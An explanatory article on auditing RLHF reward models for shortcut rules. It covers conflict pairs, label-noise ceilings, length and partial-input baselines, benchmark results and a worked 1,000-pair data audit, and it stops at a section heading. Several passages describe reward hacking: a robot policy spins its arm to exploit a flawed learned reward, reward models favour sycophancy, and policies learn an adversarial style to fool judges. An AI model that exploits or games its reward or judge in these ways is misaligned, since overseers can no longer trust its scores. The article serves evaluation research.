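# Testing whether a reward model has learned the intended rule or a shortcut

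## Reward models, preference labels and shortcuts

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score for how good the answer is. Chatbot developers train one because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. The reward model learns from many such choices. It then scores answers in place of people. The answers come from a second model, called the policy, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

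Developers usually test a reward model by holding back some of the human preference labels and measuring how often the model agrees with them. A model can score well on this test while following an unintended rule. If the better answer in most pairs is also the longer one, a model that effectively scores answers by length will match most of the labels, but it will choose wrongly when the longer answer is worse.

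### How people label the pairs

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label for the preferred one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the common ways of making them. In an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, a worker holds a conversation with the model and chooses between two candidate replies. Workers often answer on a graded scale, such as five steps from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", or eight steps with no tie. Most teams then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer was preferred. Meta used the strength when it trained Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk.

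Some preference pairs are derived from rankings, ratings or correctness checks instead of direct comparisons of two answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had workers rank four to nine answers to a prompt and took every possible pair from the ranking, so nine answers gave 36 pairs. In UltraFeedback, a dataset whose ratings come from language models, the top-rated answer is paired with a lower-rated one picked at random. In mathematics, a program can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one.

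As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be a good one. The worker only preferred it to the other answer, and both may be wrong. The label also leaves out the reason for the choice. One worker may have picked a reply because it was safer and another because it was better laid out, but the dataset records both choices the same way. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats this as a causal ambiguity in every sample, which leaves the model to infer from statistical patterns across similar pairs which qualities decided the preference and how much each counted.

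### Fitting a model to the labels

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the scores of two competitors into a probability of winning. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

p(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change any prediction.

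Training looks for the parameters that make the observed labels as probable as possible. For a pair in which the worker chose A, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Suppose the worker chose A, and the model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0. The predicted probability that A wins is then 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the scores is −(1 − 0.73), or −0.27, so a gradient step of size 1 taken directly on the scores raises A to 2.27 and lowers B to 0.73. The gap is now 1.54, the probability 0.82 and the loss 0.19. If the worker had chosen B, the initial loss would have been 1.31, and the gradient step would have lowered A and raised B by 0.73 each, a change nearly three times as large.

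In a real model, a training step changes the weights of a neural network, so it also changes the score of every other answer that the network represents in a similar way. Lambert describes the standard reward model as a pretrained language model with a small linear layer on top. This layer takes the network's internal state at the last token (the last word or word fragment) and outputs the score. Teams usually make only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. Neither the formula nor the loss contains a term for safety, truth or any other reason for a choice, so the model can lower the loss by using any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers often enough.

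A model built this way is a scalar, or explicit, reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the trained policy still defines an implicit one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write this implicit reward as r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained policy gives to answer y for prompt x, π_ref is normally the same model before training, and β is a fixed constant. The reward therefore measures how much more probable training has made the answer. A generative judge is a language model that writes an assessment of the answers before giving a verdict. *RightDiff* (2026) distinguishes off-the-shelf models prompted to judge from generative reward models, which are trained to judge.

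Whether a reward model is scalar or implicit affects how it generalizes and which mistakes to expect, even when the training labels are the same. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from the same six language models, on the same data and with the same loss. The implicit models relied more on the specific tokens in an answer, and they tended to be less accurate than the scalar models on paraphrased or translated answers. They did about as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

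### An intended rule and its rivals

Agreement accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs on which the reward model picks the answer labelled as better. Razin and colleagues count a pair with equal scores as half correct, so a model that gives every answer the same score gets 50%. Agreement accuracy compares the model with the labels, but a developer wants to know how the model compares with the intended rule, which is the criterion or ranked set of criteria that the labels are supposed to express.

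Suppose the intended rule is to prefer the safer answer and, if both are equally safe, the more helpful one. This is a priority, or lexicographic, rule, because a lower criterion decides only when the higher ones are tied. A rival rule is any other rule that picks the same answer as the intended one on most training pairs. Candidates include judging by helpfulness alone, judging by safety alone, always preferring a refusal, and using a weighted sum of the two criteria, so that enough extra helpfulness makes up for some lost safety.

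In this invented example, a user asks how to clear a blocked kitchen drain, and a careful grader marks five answers for safety from 0 to 3 and for helpfulness from 0 to 10. "Full" explains the plunger and the drain snake and warns against mixing cleaning products (3 for safety, 8 for helpfulness). "Short" only recommends a plunger (3, 4). "Refusal" declines and mentions plumbers (3, 1). "Risky" is the most thorough and covers chemical cleaners, but leaves out the warning (2, 9). "Bad" recommends a mixture that gives off toxic gas and leaves the drain blocked (0, 0). The weighted sum is three times the safety grade plus the helpfulness grade.

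| Pair | Intended rule | Helpfulness only | Safety only | Any refusal wins | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or Bad | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| Full or Risky | Full | Risky | Full | no verdict | Full |
| Short or Risky | Short | Risky | Short | no verdict | Risky |
| Full or Refusal | Full | Full | tie | Refusal | Full |
| Refusal or Risky | Refusal | Risky | Refusal | Refusal | Risky |

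The pair of Refusal and Bad cannot distinguish the rules because all five favour the same answer, so any of them would score 100% on a dataset made up only of such pairs. The other four are conflict pairs, which are preference pairs on which two criteria, or two candidate rules, favour different answers. In Short against Risky, the criteria themselves conflict because one answer is safer and the other is more helpful. In Full against Refusal, the criteria do not conflict because both answers are equally safe, so the pair only detects a model that rewards refusal itself or ignores helpfulness. The conflict rate for a rival rule is the share of pairs in a dataset on which it and the intended rule disagree.

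The weighted sum is harder to test for. With a weight of 3, the less safe answer wins whenever its lead in helpfulness is more than three times its deficit in safety, so Risky beats Short but loses to Full. With any weight above 10, the sum agrees with the priority rule on every possible pair, because no lead in helpfulness can exceed 10 on these scales. Some weighted sums are therefore harmless, and a few conflict pairs with small helpfulness gaps will not expose the harmful ones.

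The data determine which rules are rivals, and a shortcut is a rival rule that the model has learned. Many shortcuts rely on a spurious feature, a property of an answer that correlates with the label but does not make the answer better under the intended rule. An apologetic opening could be one if most refusals in the data begin that way and most refusals were preferred. To isolate such a feature, a tester can use a counterfactual pair, which is an answer and an edited copy that differs, as far as possible, only in that feature. A tester can also use a tied pair, which is two answers that are equally good under the intended rule. Any consistent preference on tied pairs must come from something outside the rule.

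### Where the idea comes from

The word "shortcut" in this sense comes from image recognition, but the worry is much older. Psychologists have long known that animals can solve a task using a cue the experimenter overlooked. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many separate failures under this name. Its toy example is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned where the shapes were, so it did well on new images with the same arrangement but did no better than random guessing once the positions changed.

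At least three rules fit those training images: the shape, the position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A test set drawn from the same source cannot show which one the model learned, because all three fit the test images too. Geirhos and colleagues therefore define shortcuts as rules that work on data like the training data but fail on data that differs from it systematically. Whether a model learns a shortcut also depends on its design. They note that a convolutional network, which processes every part of an image in the same way, could not have learned the position shortcut.

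Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this question in reward models in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three simulated robot tasks for which a true reward function already existed: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch. The true reward supplied the labels, so human labelling errors could not explain a failure. They fitted a reward model to 52,326 preference pairs and checked it on 1,770 more, built from separate robot runs. Then they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and compared the two.

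On the reaching task, the learned reward matched the preference label in 96.6% of test pairs, but the policy trained on it succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 82.7% for the policy trained on the true reward. The policy trained on the learned reward folded up the robot arm and spun it very fast. In the training data, states with high reward had slightly higher joint speeds, and the learned reward increased slightly with speed. The spinning arm reached speeds far beyond any in the data, so its learned reward was high.

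Tien and colleagues checked whether the bad policy was due to a failure of reinforcement learning by scoring both policies with the learned reward. The spinning arm got about 45 and the competent one about 3, so the optimization had worked and the learned reward was wrong. They used the term reward misidentification for cases where a learned reward has low test error, but optimizing it produces a policy that behaves poorly under the true reward.

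The feeding task is an even clearer example of a rival rule. The learned reward tracked the signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's, when it should have tracked the distance between them. Both shrink together when the spoon approaches from the front, as it did in nearly all the training runs. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the distance grows but the signed difference keeps falling, so the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved behind the patient's head.

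These were small networks with two hidden layers, and their inputs were short lists of joint angles and distances. The results show that a network can agree almost perfectly with plentiful, correct labels and still learn a badly wrong rule. They don't show how often this happens in language models, which start from far richer representations, but researchers have raised the same concern about those models. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe a reward model trained on data where the chosen answers mostly agree with the user. It learns to reward agreement, then misranks pairs in which the better answer disagrees. *DynaCF* (2026) adds formatting patterns, confidence markers and template-like phrases to the list of possible shortcuts.

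### Bad labels, wrong rules and exploited models

A policy can turn out badly because of the labels, the reward model or the optimization, and researchers use the term "reward hacking" for more than one of these problems. Ye and colleagues use it for a reward model that relies on spurious features. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a policy optimizing an imperfect reward. The survey also sorts the problems of RLHF by the stage at which they arise, which is more useful because the remedies differ by stage.

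Sometimes the labels do not match the intended rule. Workers who are tired, or unsure what counts as safe, may mark Refusal above Full, although the two are equally safe and Full is far more helpful. Casper and colleagues note that workers looking for text that satisfies certain constraints can come to prefer evasive answers, and they cite three studies in which annotators agreed with each other, or with the researchers, on only 63% to 77% of comparisons. If a reward model fits such labels accurately, its errors come from the labels. Anyone can check for this problem without a model by comparing the labels on a sample of pairs with the written rule. The fix is better instructions or new labels.

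In other cases the labels are right, but the reward model has learned a rule other than the intended one. Casper and colleagues class this as a fundamental limitation of RLHF, because many reward functions can fit the same feedback even with unlimited data. Collecting more pairs of the same kind is then a poor use of effort. An audit distribution, which is a fixed set of prompts and answers for testing the reward model, exposes the fault if it contains pairs on which the candidate rules disagree.

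A policy can exploit even a reward model that does well on every fixed test. Optimization moves the policy towards answers with unusually high scores, and some of those scores are errors on answers unlike any the reward model has seen. The optimized policy's answers form the policy-induced distribution, and an audit set assembled beforehand may contain nothing like them. Policies can also exploit generative judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that even policies trained with a reasoning judge got strong benchmark results by learning an adversarial style of answer.

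In the robot experiments by Tien and colleagues, the reward model learned a wrong rule, since the labels were correct by construction. The wrong rule became apparent when the policy exploited it. Improving the reward model cannot fix a related failure. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of the video game CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. Agents could learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin, even though the reward for the coin was correct.

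## What an agreement score can and cannot show

How much a developer can learn from a reward model's agreement accuracy depends mainly on how often the intended rule and alternative rules disagree on the test pairs, and on how many labels are wrong.

### What a shortcut scores

For a large set of held-out pairs without ties, let c be the conflict rate between the intended rule and one rival. Let ε be the label noise, the chance that the answer labeled better is actually worse under the intended rule. Assume for now that the noise is symmetric, meaning this chance is the same for every pair.

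A model that follows the intended rule perfectly matches every correct label and misses every wrong one, so it scores 1 − ε on average. A model that follows the rival rule does equally well on the pairs where the two rules agree. On the conflict pairs it always picks the worse answer, so it matches only the wrong labels. Its score is therefore

(1 − c)(1 − ε) + cε = 1 − ε − c(1 − 2ε).

With a conflict rate of 5% and label noise of 25%, a model that follows the intended rule scores 75% and one that follows the rival rule scores 72.5%. The second model gets every conflict pair wrong, and its score is 2.5 points lower as a result. With perfect labels the gap would be 5 points, so noise lowers both scores and narrows the gap between them.

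Symmetric noise is a generous assumption, because the gap depends on the noise among the conflict pairs, and workers may find those pairs harder than the rest. In the drain example, a worker in a hurry might overlook the missing warning and choose Risky, the thorough answer. If workers did this on more than half of the conflict pairs, a model that judged by helpfulness alone would score higher than one that followed the intended rule, and a developer who kept the best-scoring model would keep the shortcut.

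### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose a tester wants to know which of the two rules a model follows. The tester accepts a 5% chance of passing a model that follows the rival, and wants at least an 80% chance of passing one that follows the intended rule. The usual approximation for the number of random pairs is

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

where p₀ is the rival's expected score, p₁ is the intended rule's, and the constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution for error rates of 5% and 20%. For 72.5% against 75%, n is about 1,900.

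On conflict pairs alone, the intended rule matches 75% of the labels and the rival matches 25%. Eight conflict pairs are enough if the tester passes any model that matches at least five labels. A model that follows the rival would pass 2.7% of the time, and one that follows the intended rule would pass 88.6% of the time. (Six pairs with a pass mark of four would also be just enough.) At a conflict rate of 5%, about 160 random pairs contain eight conflict pairs, so a tester who can recognize them needs less than a tenth of the 1,900 random pairs. The two rules give identical verdicts on about 1,800 of the 1,900, and those pairs add only chance variation.

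The number of random pairs rises steeply as conflicts become rarer. With 25% noise:

| Conflict rate | Intended rule scores | Rival rule scores | Random pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 65% | about 130 |
| 5% | 75% | 72.5% | about 1,900 |
| 1% | 75% | 74.5% | about 47,000 |

Real models mix rules, so real tests need more than eight conflict pairs. Suppose 5% of pairs are conflict pairs, and a model follows the intended rule on 80% of them and the rival rule on the rest. It departs from the intended rule on only 1% of all pairs, which puts it in the bottom row of the table. On conflict pairs alone, it would match 65% of the labels, while a model that always follows the intended rule would match 75%. A tester would need about 130 conflict pairs to tell the two models apart.

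These figures also assume that the tester knows the rate of label noise. A score of 72.5% fits a rival rule with 25% noise and the intended rule with 27.5% noise equally well, and adding more random pairs cannot show which explanation is correct. On conflict pairs, the tester only needs to know that most of the labels are correct, because the intended rule then matches more than half of them and the rival rule matches fewer than half.

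### The noise ceiling

If labelers err with probability ε, a model that follows the intended rule perfectly still scores only 1 − ε. This limit is called the noise ceiling. Developers can estimate it from how often two people give the same pair the same label. If both people err independently with probability ε, the probability that they agree is (1 − ε)² + ε², where the first term covers both being right and the second covers both being wrong.

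OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that the training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, whose labels were not used in training, agreed 77.3% of the time. If labellers make errors independently, these rates imply that about 16% and 13% of the labels are wrong, so a perfect reward model would score about 84% and 87%. A reward model that scores 76% on such labels is therefore not better than people at judging answers, even though the training labellers agreed with each other less often than that.

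The ceiling differs between criteria, which matters for a priority rule. For *RMB* (2024), a benchmark of reward models, annotators agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons. If these rates are for agreement between two annotators, the ceilings are about 82% and 92%, so a score of 82% would be excellent on helpfulness but mediocre on harmlessness. The ceiling also differs between tasks. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of instruction following, reports an average human agreement of 67.0% over 11 task categories, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3%.

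OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) offers a rough check on the independence assumption. Workers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and taking the majority of three workers' labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The simple model predicts about 78%, so much of the noise in that dataset seems to have been random errors that more votes can cancel out. Agreement also varied, from about 65% for the least proficient workers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient workers on the easiest. If conflict pairs are among the harder comparisons, an average noise figure will understate the noise in their labels.

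Shared mistakes do not show up in agreement rates. If every worker prefers evasive answers, they will agree with each other perfectly and all be wrong. Because such mistakes are predictable, a reward model can learn them and even score above the ceiling.

Workers may also follow instructions that differ from the rule the developer ultimately cares about. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had workers put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Agreement with labels held out from the training data could only measure how well the reward model had learned to put helpfulness first.

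### Baselines that cannot know the rule

An agreement score of 70% is less impressive if a trivial rule gets 65% on the same pairs. It therefore helps to test them with a scorer that lacks information the intended rule requires, such as one that sees only the length of each answer, only the start of each answer, or the answers without the prompt.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried the length rule on three datasets. WebGPT has human labels on long answers to questions, Stack has technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has conversations with machine-made labels. They also trained reward models on each original dataset and on a version with pairs removed so that the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one.

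| Dataset | Always pick the longer answer | Standard reward model | Model trained on length-balanced pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 61.9% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 73.1% |

The length rule alone achieves 44% to 50% of the trained models' improvement over guessing. Balancing the lengths lowered accuracy in every case, and on WebGPT the resulting model was barely better than chance. Some of that drop may come from having fewer training pairs. Length is also not a purely spurious cue, since a longer answer can contain more useful information.

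Another of their experiments shows that the agreement score may reveal little about a model's reliance on length. They added training pairs in which the preferred answer responded to the prompt and the rejected answer was taken from a different prompt. On RLCD, the agreement score stayed at 80%, but the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.67 to 0.43.

The length bias also affected the policies. Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. Language models simulated the human judges in these comparisons, and the researchers warn that these models may also favour longer answers. The experiments are from 2023 and used 7-billion-parameter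 models, so the exact figures are mostly of historical interest. Running the length rule on a new dataset, however, takes minutes.

Evidence about missing prompts comes mainly from mathematics. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) deleted the problem statement before scoring solutions and found that the rewards barely changed. The rewards changed substantially when they altered numbers in the input or disrupted the flow of the reasoning. They conclude that the models mostly assess whether a solution is internally consistent. Their test differs from a true no-prompt baseline because the models had seen prompts during training, and because a solution often repeats enough of the problem for a reader to reconstruct it. The result is still worrying because a coherent solution to the wrong problem should get a low score.

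A benchmark can also be designed so that a scorer must use the prompt to succeed. *RMGAP* (2026) starts from four answers in different styles and adds four prompts, each written to make a different answer best. A scorer that ignores the prompt ranks the answers the same way every time, so it can be right for only one of the four prompts.

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on only the first part of each answer, keeping the same fraction of both answers in every training pair. They tested the models on RewardBench, a widely used public benchmark. With Skywork-Preference, a dataset of about 80,000 pairs, the models trained on full answers and on the first half of each answer both scored 75.9%, while those trained on the first 40% and 25% scored 76.4% and 69.9%. With RLHFlow, keeping half of each answer raised the score from 66.0% to 72.2%, but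 keeping only a quarter lowered it to 55.6%. With UltraFeedback, the score fell from 73.9% to 73.3% at half length and to 63.6% at a quarter.

Those totals combine large changes in opposite directions. When Qi and colleagues halved the Skywork answers, the overall score changed by 0.03 points, but accuracy on the benchmark's chat pairs fell from 80.7% to 73.2% and accuracy on its reasoning pairs rose from 70.4% to 77.7%.

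Qi and colleagues trained these models on truncated answers but describe them as judging full ones, so the models are not strict partial-input baselines. A second experiment comes closer, because its models are described as evaluated on truncated versions of UltraFeedback. Average accuracy over four criteria was 88% with full answers, 88.25% with the first half and 70.5% with the first tenth.

A scorer can legitimately rely on the start of an answer. In an example from Qi and colleagues, the question is whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, and the first sentence of each answer is enough to judge it. But if the intended rule depends on a safety warning that may come in the last line, a scorer that reads only the first half of the answer cannot be applying that rule, however well it does on the test. Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated data may improve the metrics while moving models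 further from human values.

A high baseline score shows that the dataset rewards a rule nobody intended. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, call such a dataset cheatable and show that a low baseline score does not prove a dataset is free of such rules. They built artificial datasets with trivial patterns that no model could detect from part of the input. They also tested SNLI, a dataset in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. A model that saw only the second sentence, plus some trivial patterns from the first, solved 15% of the examples that earlier work had classed as hard. Similarly, in preference data, the better answer might tend to repeat words from the prompt. A scorer that doesn't see the prompt would miss this pattern, and so would a rule based on length.

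An agreement score does not show which rule the trained model follows. If always choosing the longer answer gets 63.1% of pairs right and the model gets 80%, the model must differ from the length rule on at least 16.9% of pairs, but it may still follow length on many of the others, or follow some other shortcut. Equal scores show even less, because two scorers that both get 63% right can disagree on up to 74% of the pairs if they never make the same mistake. Singhal and colleagues got closer to identifying the rule by looking at individual errors. When their reward models were confidently wrong about a training pair, it was overwhelmingly because the longer answer was the worse one.

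### Why more of the same data does not help

When an agreement score is ambiguous, collecting more labeled pairs from the same prompts, answer-writing models and workers may not help, because it leaves the conflict rate (the share of pairs on which the intended rule and its rival prefer different answers) unchanged. If that rate is zero, the two rules get the same score however many pairs are collected.

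If the conflict rate is small but above zero, extra training data provide some evidence about which rule is intended. At a conflict rate of 5% and with 25% label noise, 100,000 pairs include 5,000 conflict pairs, with 3,750 labels favouring the intended rule and 1,250 favouring the rival. A flexible enough model could in principle learn to follow the intended rule on these pairs. But the other 95,000 pairs fit both rules equally well, so a model that has settled on the rival can reduce its loss only slightly by changing. A larger random test sample gives a more precise estimate of the agreement score but doesn't make the score easier to interpret.

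More labels from the same people cannot reveal their shared mistakes either. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on the method, warned that it is perilous to evaluate a model with the same workers who trained it. A model that passes such a test fits the workers' judgments, but those judgments may not capture what the developer cares about. In that study, the researchers agreed with their hired workers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% of the time on summaries, where guessing would give 25% agreement.

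### Where reward-model benchmarks stand

Public benchmarks mostly report agreement accuracy by subject. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to RewardBench, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unused questions from real users. For most prompts, a model must score the single correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing gets 25%. The overall score is the unweighted average over six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties.

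The best model in Malik and colleagues' results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on focus and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% on precise instruction following. A year later, *Skill-RM* (2026) listed 85.0% for its own best system, only 0.9 points higher. Leading models from the first RewardBench scored 20 or more points lower on the new one. Scores on the two benchmarks also correlated less closely for outside models than for those Malik and colleagues trained, which they see as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the older benchmark.

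None of these figures is broken down by conflict cell, a group of pairs defined by which answer each criterion or candidate rule favours. This matters in the safety domain, where each prompt comes with one answer that at least partly declines and three that comply, and the declining answer is always correct. A model that rewards any refusal could therefore get a perfect score. In terms of the drain example, the domain has many pairs like Refusal against Bad but none like Full against Refusal.

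In the instruction-following domain, an answer has to be good and also satisfy a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u". Malik and colleagues deliberately removed conflicts between these two criteria, because they could not say whether a poor answer that meets the constraint is better than a good one that misses it. They took all four answers to a prompt from the same model, to keep quality roughly equal, and dropped the strictest constraints, which damaged the answers too much. This is a sensible choice for a general benchmark, since a pair that puts the criteria in conflict has no correct label until somebody has ranked the criteria. A developer with a written priority rule has already done so, and can therefore label the pairs that a public benchmark has to leave out.

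The ties domain does test something close to tied pairs. For a question such as "name a color of the rainbow", a model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. The domain has only 102 prompts, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) left them out because its judge picks one best answer.

Papers still normally report accuracy by subject. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) gives accuracy by subset for RewardBench, and *RM-OPD* (2026) does so for most of its eight benchmarks. *RM-OPD* also splits each four-answer problem in RewardBench 2 into three separate comparisons, which raises the score for guessing to 50%, so its figures can't be compared with the originals. The main exception to reporting by subject is RM-Bench, which groups its pairs by whether style favours the better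 answer. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces results in which one Skywork model averages 67.6%, but scores 88.9% on the easy pairs and 42.1% on the hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

*Omni-Reward* (2025) shows that breaking down an agreement score by conflict takes little extra work. The researchers first asked each judge which answer it preferred without giving it a criterion. They then supplied a written criterion and compared the judge's accuracy on pairs where its first choice had been right with its accuracy on pairs where that choice had been wrong. Average accuracy was 26.32% lower on the second group for GPT-4o-mini and 18.50% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of that drop would appear even in a judge that applied the criterion faithfully, because pairs that a judge gets wrong at first are more likely to be difficult or mislabelled. Splitting the pairs by features of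 the answers before any model judges them would avoid this problem.

### What agreement accuracy is good for

Agreement accuracy is easy to measure because it reuses labels the developer already has and requires only one score per answer. A team can therefore compute it for every training run and catch gross faults such as reversed labels.

A low score can also rule a model out. If the noise is symmetric with rate ε, a model that scores s disagrees with the intended rule on a share (1 − ε − s) / (1 − 2ε) of the pairs. With 25% noise, a model that scores 60% disagrees with the rule on about 30% of the pairs, and further tests are unlikely to show that it is acceptable. Malik and colleagues call accuracy necessary but not sufficient for a good reward model. The worst model they tried, which scored 6.1% after training on reversed labels, made the policy considerably worse than before.

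The same formula shows why a good score is much less conclusive. At 74%, the model departs from the intended rule on only 2% of pairs, but if the conflict rate is 5%, those could be 40% of the conflict pairs. The developer would find the fault quickly by measuring agreement accuracy on conflict pairs alone, but collecting those pairs requires knowing which rival rules to look for.

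## Auditing the training data for rules that fit the labels

Before training, a developer can look for rival rules by applying the intended rule and each rival to the same pairs and counting the pairs on which they differ.

### The audit step by step

The developer first writes the intended rule so that a second person could apply it. A rule such as "prefer the safer answer, then the more helpful one" also needs to specify what makes an answer unsafe, how small a difference in safety counts as a tie, and how to grade a refusal of a harmless request. Developers can also state the criteria in the wrong order. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) states that its labelling rule puts helpfulness before harmlessness, but then explains that the less helpful answer wins if it is less harmful, which is the reverse order. To check the wording, two people can grade the same hundred pairs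 independently. Where their grades differ, the rule probably needs another sentence.

Next, the developer lists features that might separate chosen answers from rejected ones, including biases found in earlier research. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and overconfidence. It also found biases related to the styles of particular language models and to the order of the answers. The list should also cover how the data was produced, such as which model wrote each answer and which worker labelled it, and any features specific to the subject. For household questions, those might include refusals, warnings and numbered steps.

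The developer then scores every pair on every feature. Simple counts are enough for some features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, counts characters to measure length and line breaks to measure the number of paragraphs. For a feature such as refusal, a language model can mark each answer. The pair's score is the first answer's value minus the second's, so for refusal it is +1 if only the first refuses, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. The pairs also need grades on the intended criteria, which cost the most because a person has to read the answers. Grading a random sample saves money but turns up few conflict pairs if the conflict rate is low.

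The fourth step is to measure how each feature correlates with the label. It helps to record how often the two answers in a pair differ on the feature and, when they do, how often the label favours the answer that has it. Neither figure shows why the workers chose that answer. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) points out that the options usually differ in many ways at once. Workers may prefer a refusal because it is a refusal or because it is safer, so the developer should repeat the count among pairs whose two answers are equally safe.

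Finally, the developer applies each rival rule to all the pairs and counts how often it disagrees with the intended rule, which gives the conflict rate. This count does not use the labels, so labelling errors cannot distort it, but grading errors can.

### A worked example with 1,000 pairs

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of answers to household questions like the one about the blocked drain. A careful grader has marked every answer for safety and helpfulness, and hired workers have supplied the labels. The pairs fall into four groups.

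| Kind of pair | Pairs | Labels that match the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is both safer and more helpful | 420 | 378 (90%) |
| One answer is safer, the other more helpful | 60 | 24 (40%) |
| Equally safe, one more helpful | 480 | 408 (85%) |
| Equally helpful, one safer | 40 | 30 (75%) |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 840 (84%) |

On the 60 pairs where the criteria conflict, the workers chose the safer answer only 24 times (40%), well below the overall figure of 84%. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 53%. Because that range includes 50%, the developer can't be sure that the workers prefer helpfulness to safety, but they clearly aren't applying the intended rule reliably.

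The developer then applies the rival rules. In the last column, a rule gets half a point for each pair it does not decide.

| Rule | Pairs with a verdict | Disagreements with the intended rule | Match with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | 1,000 | 0 | 84.0% |
| Helpfulness only | 960 | 60 | 84.2% |
| Weighted sum (3 × safety + helpfulness) | 1,000 | 25 | 85.1% |
| Safety only | 520 | 0 | 67.2% |
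| Longer answer wins | 1,000 | 330 | 65.0% |
| Any refusal wins | 200 | 20 | 56.0% |

Two of the rivals fit the labels better than the intended rule does. The weighted sum disagrees with the intended rule on 25 of the 60 conflict pairs, and the workers sided with the weighted sum on 18 of those and with the intended rule on the other 7. The weighted sum therefore matches 851 labels, 11 more than the intended rule's 840. A reward model that learned the weighted sum would have a higher agreement score than one that learned the intended rule.

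The longer-answer rule is less worrying than its match with the labels might suggest, because an ordinary agreement test would catch a model that followed length alone. Such a model would score 65%, far below 84%. The test can miss rival rules that have few disagreements and pick an answer in nearly every pair.

Ranking by safety alone never contradicts the intended rule, but it gives no verdict on the 480 pairs whose answers are equally safe. A model that had learned only this rule would have to rank those answers by some other feature, so the table needs a column for verdicts.

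The fourth step matters for refusals. In 200 pairs, exactly one answer is a refusal, and the workers preferred it in 160 of them, or 80%. But the refusal was also the safer answer in 180 of the 200. In the other 20, the two answers were equally safe and the refusal was less helpful, and the workers chose it only 5 times. They don't seem to prefer refusals for their own sake. A reward model could still learn to prefer them, because the refusal is the worse answer in only 20 of the 1,000 pairs, and 5 of those have the wrong label.

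### Whether the labels carry the criterion

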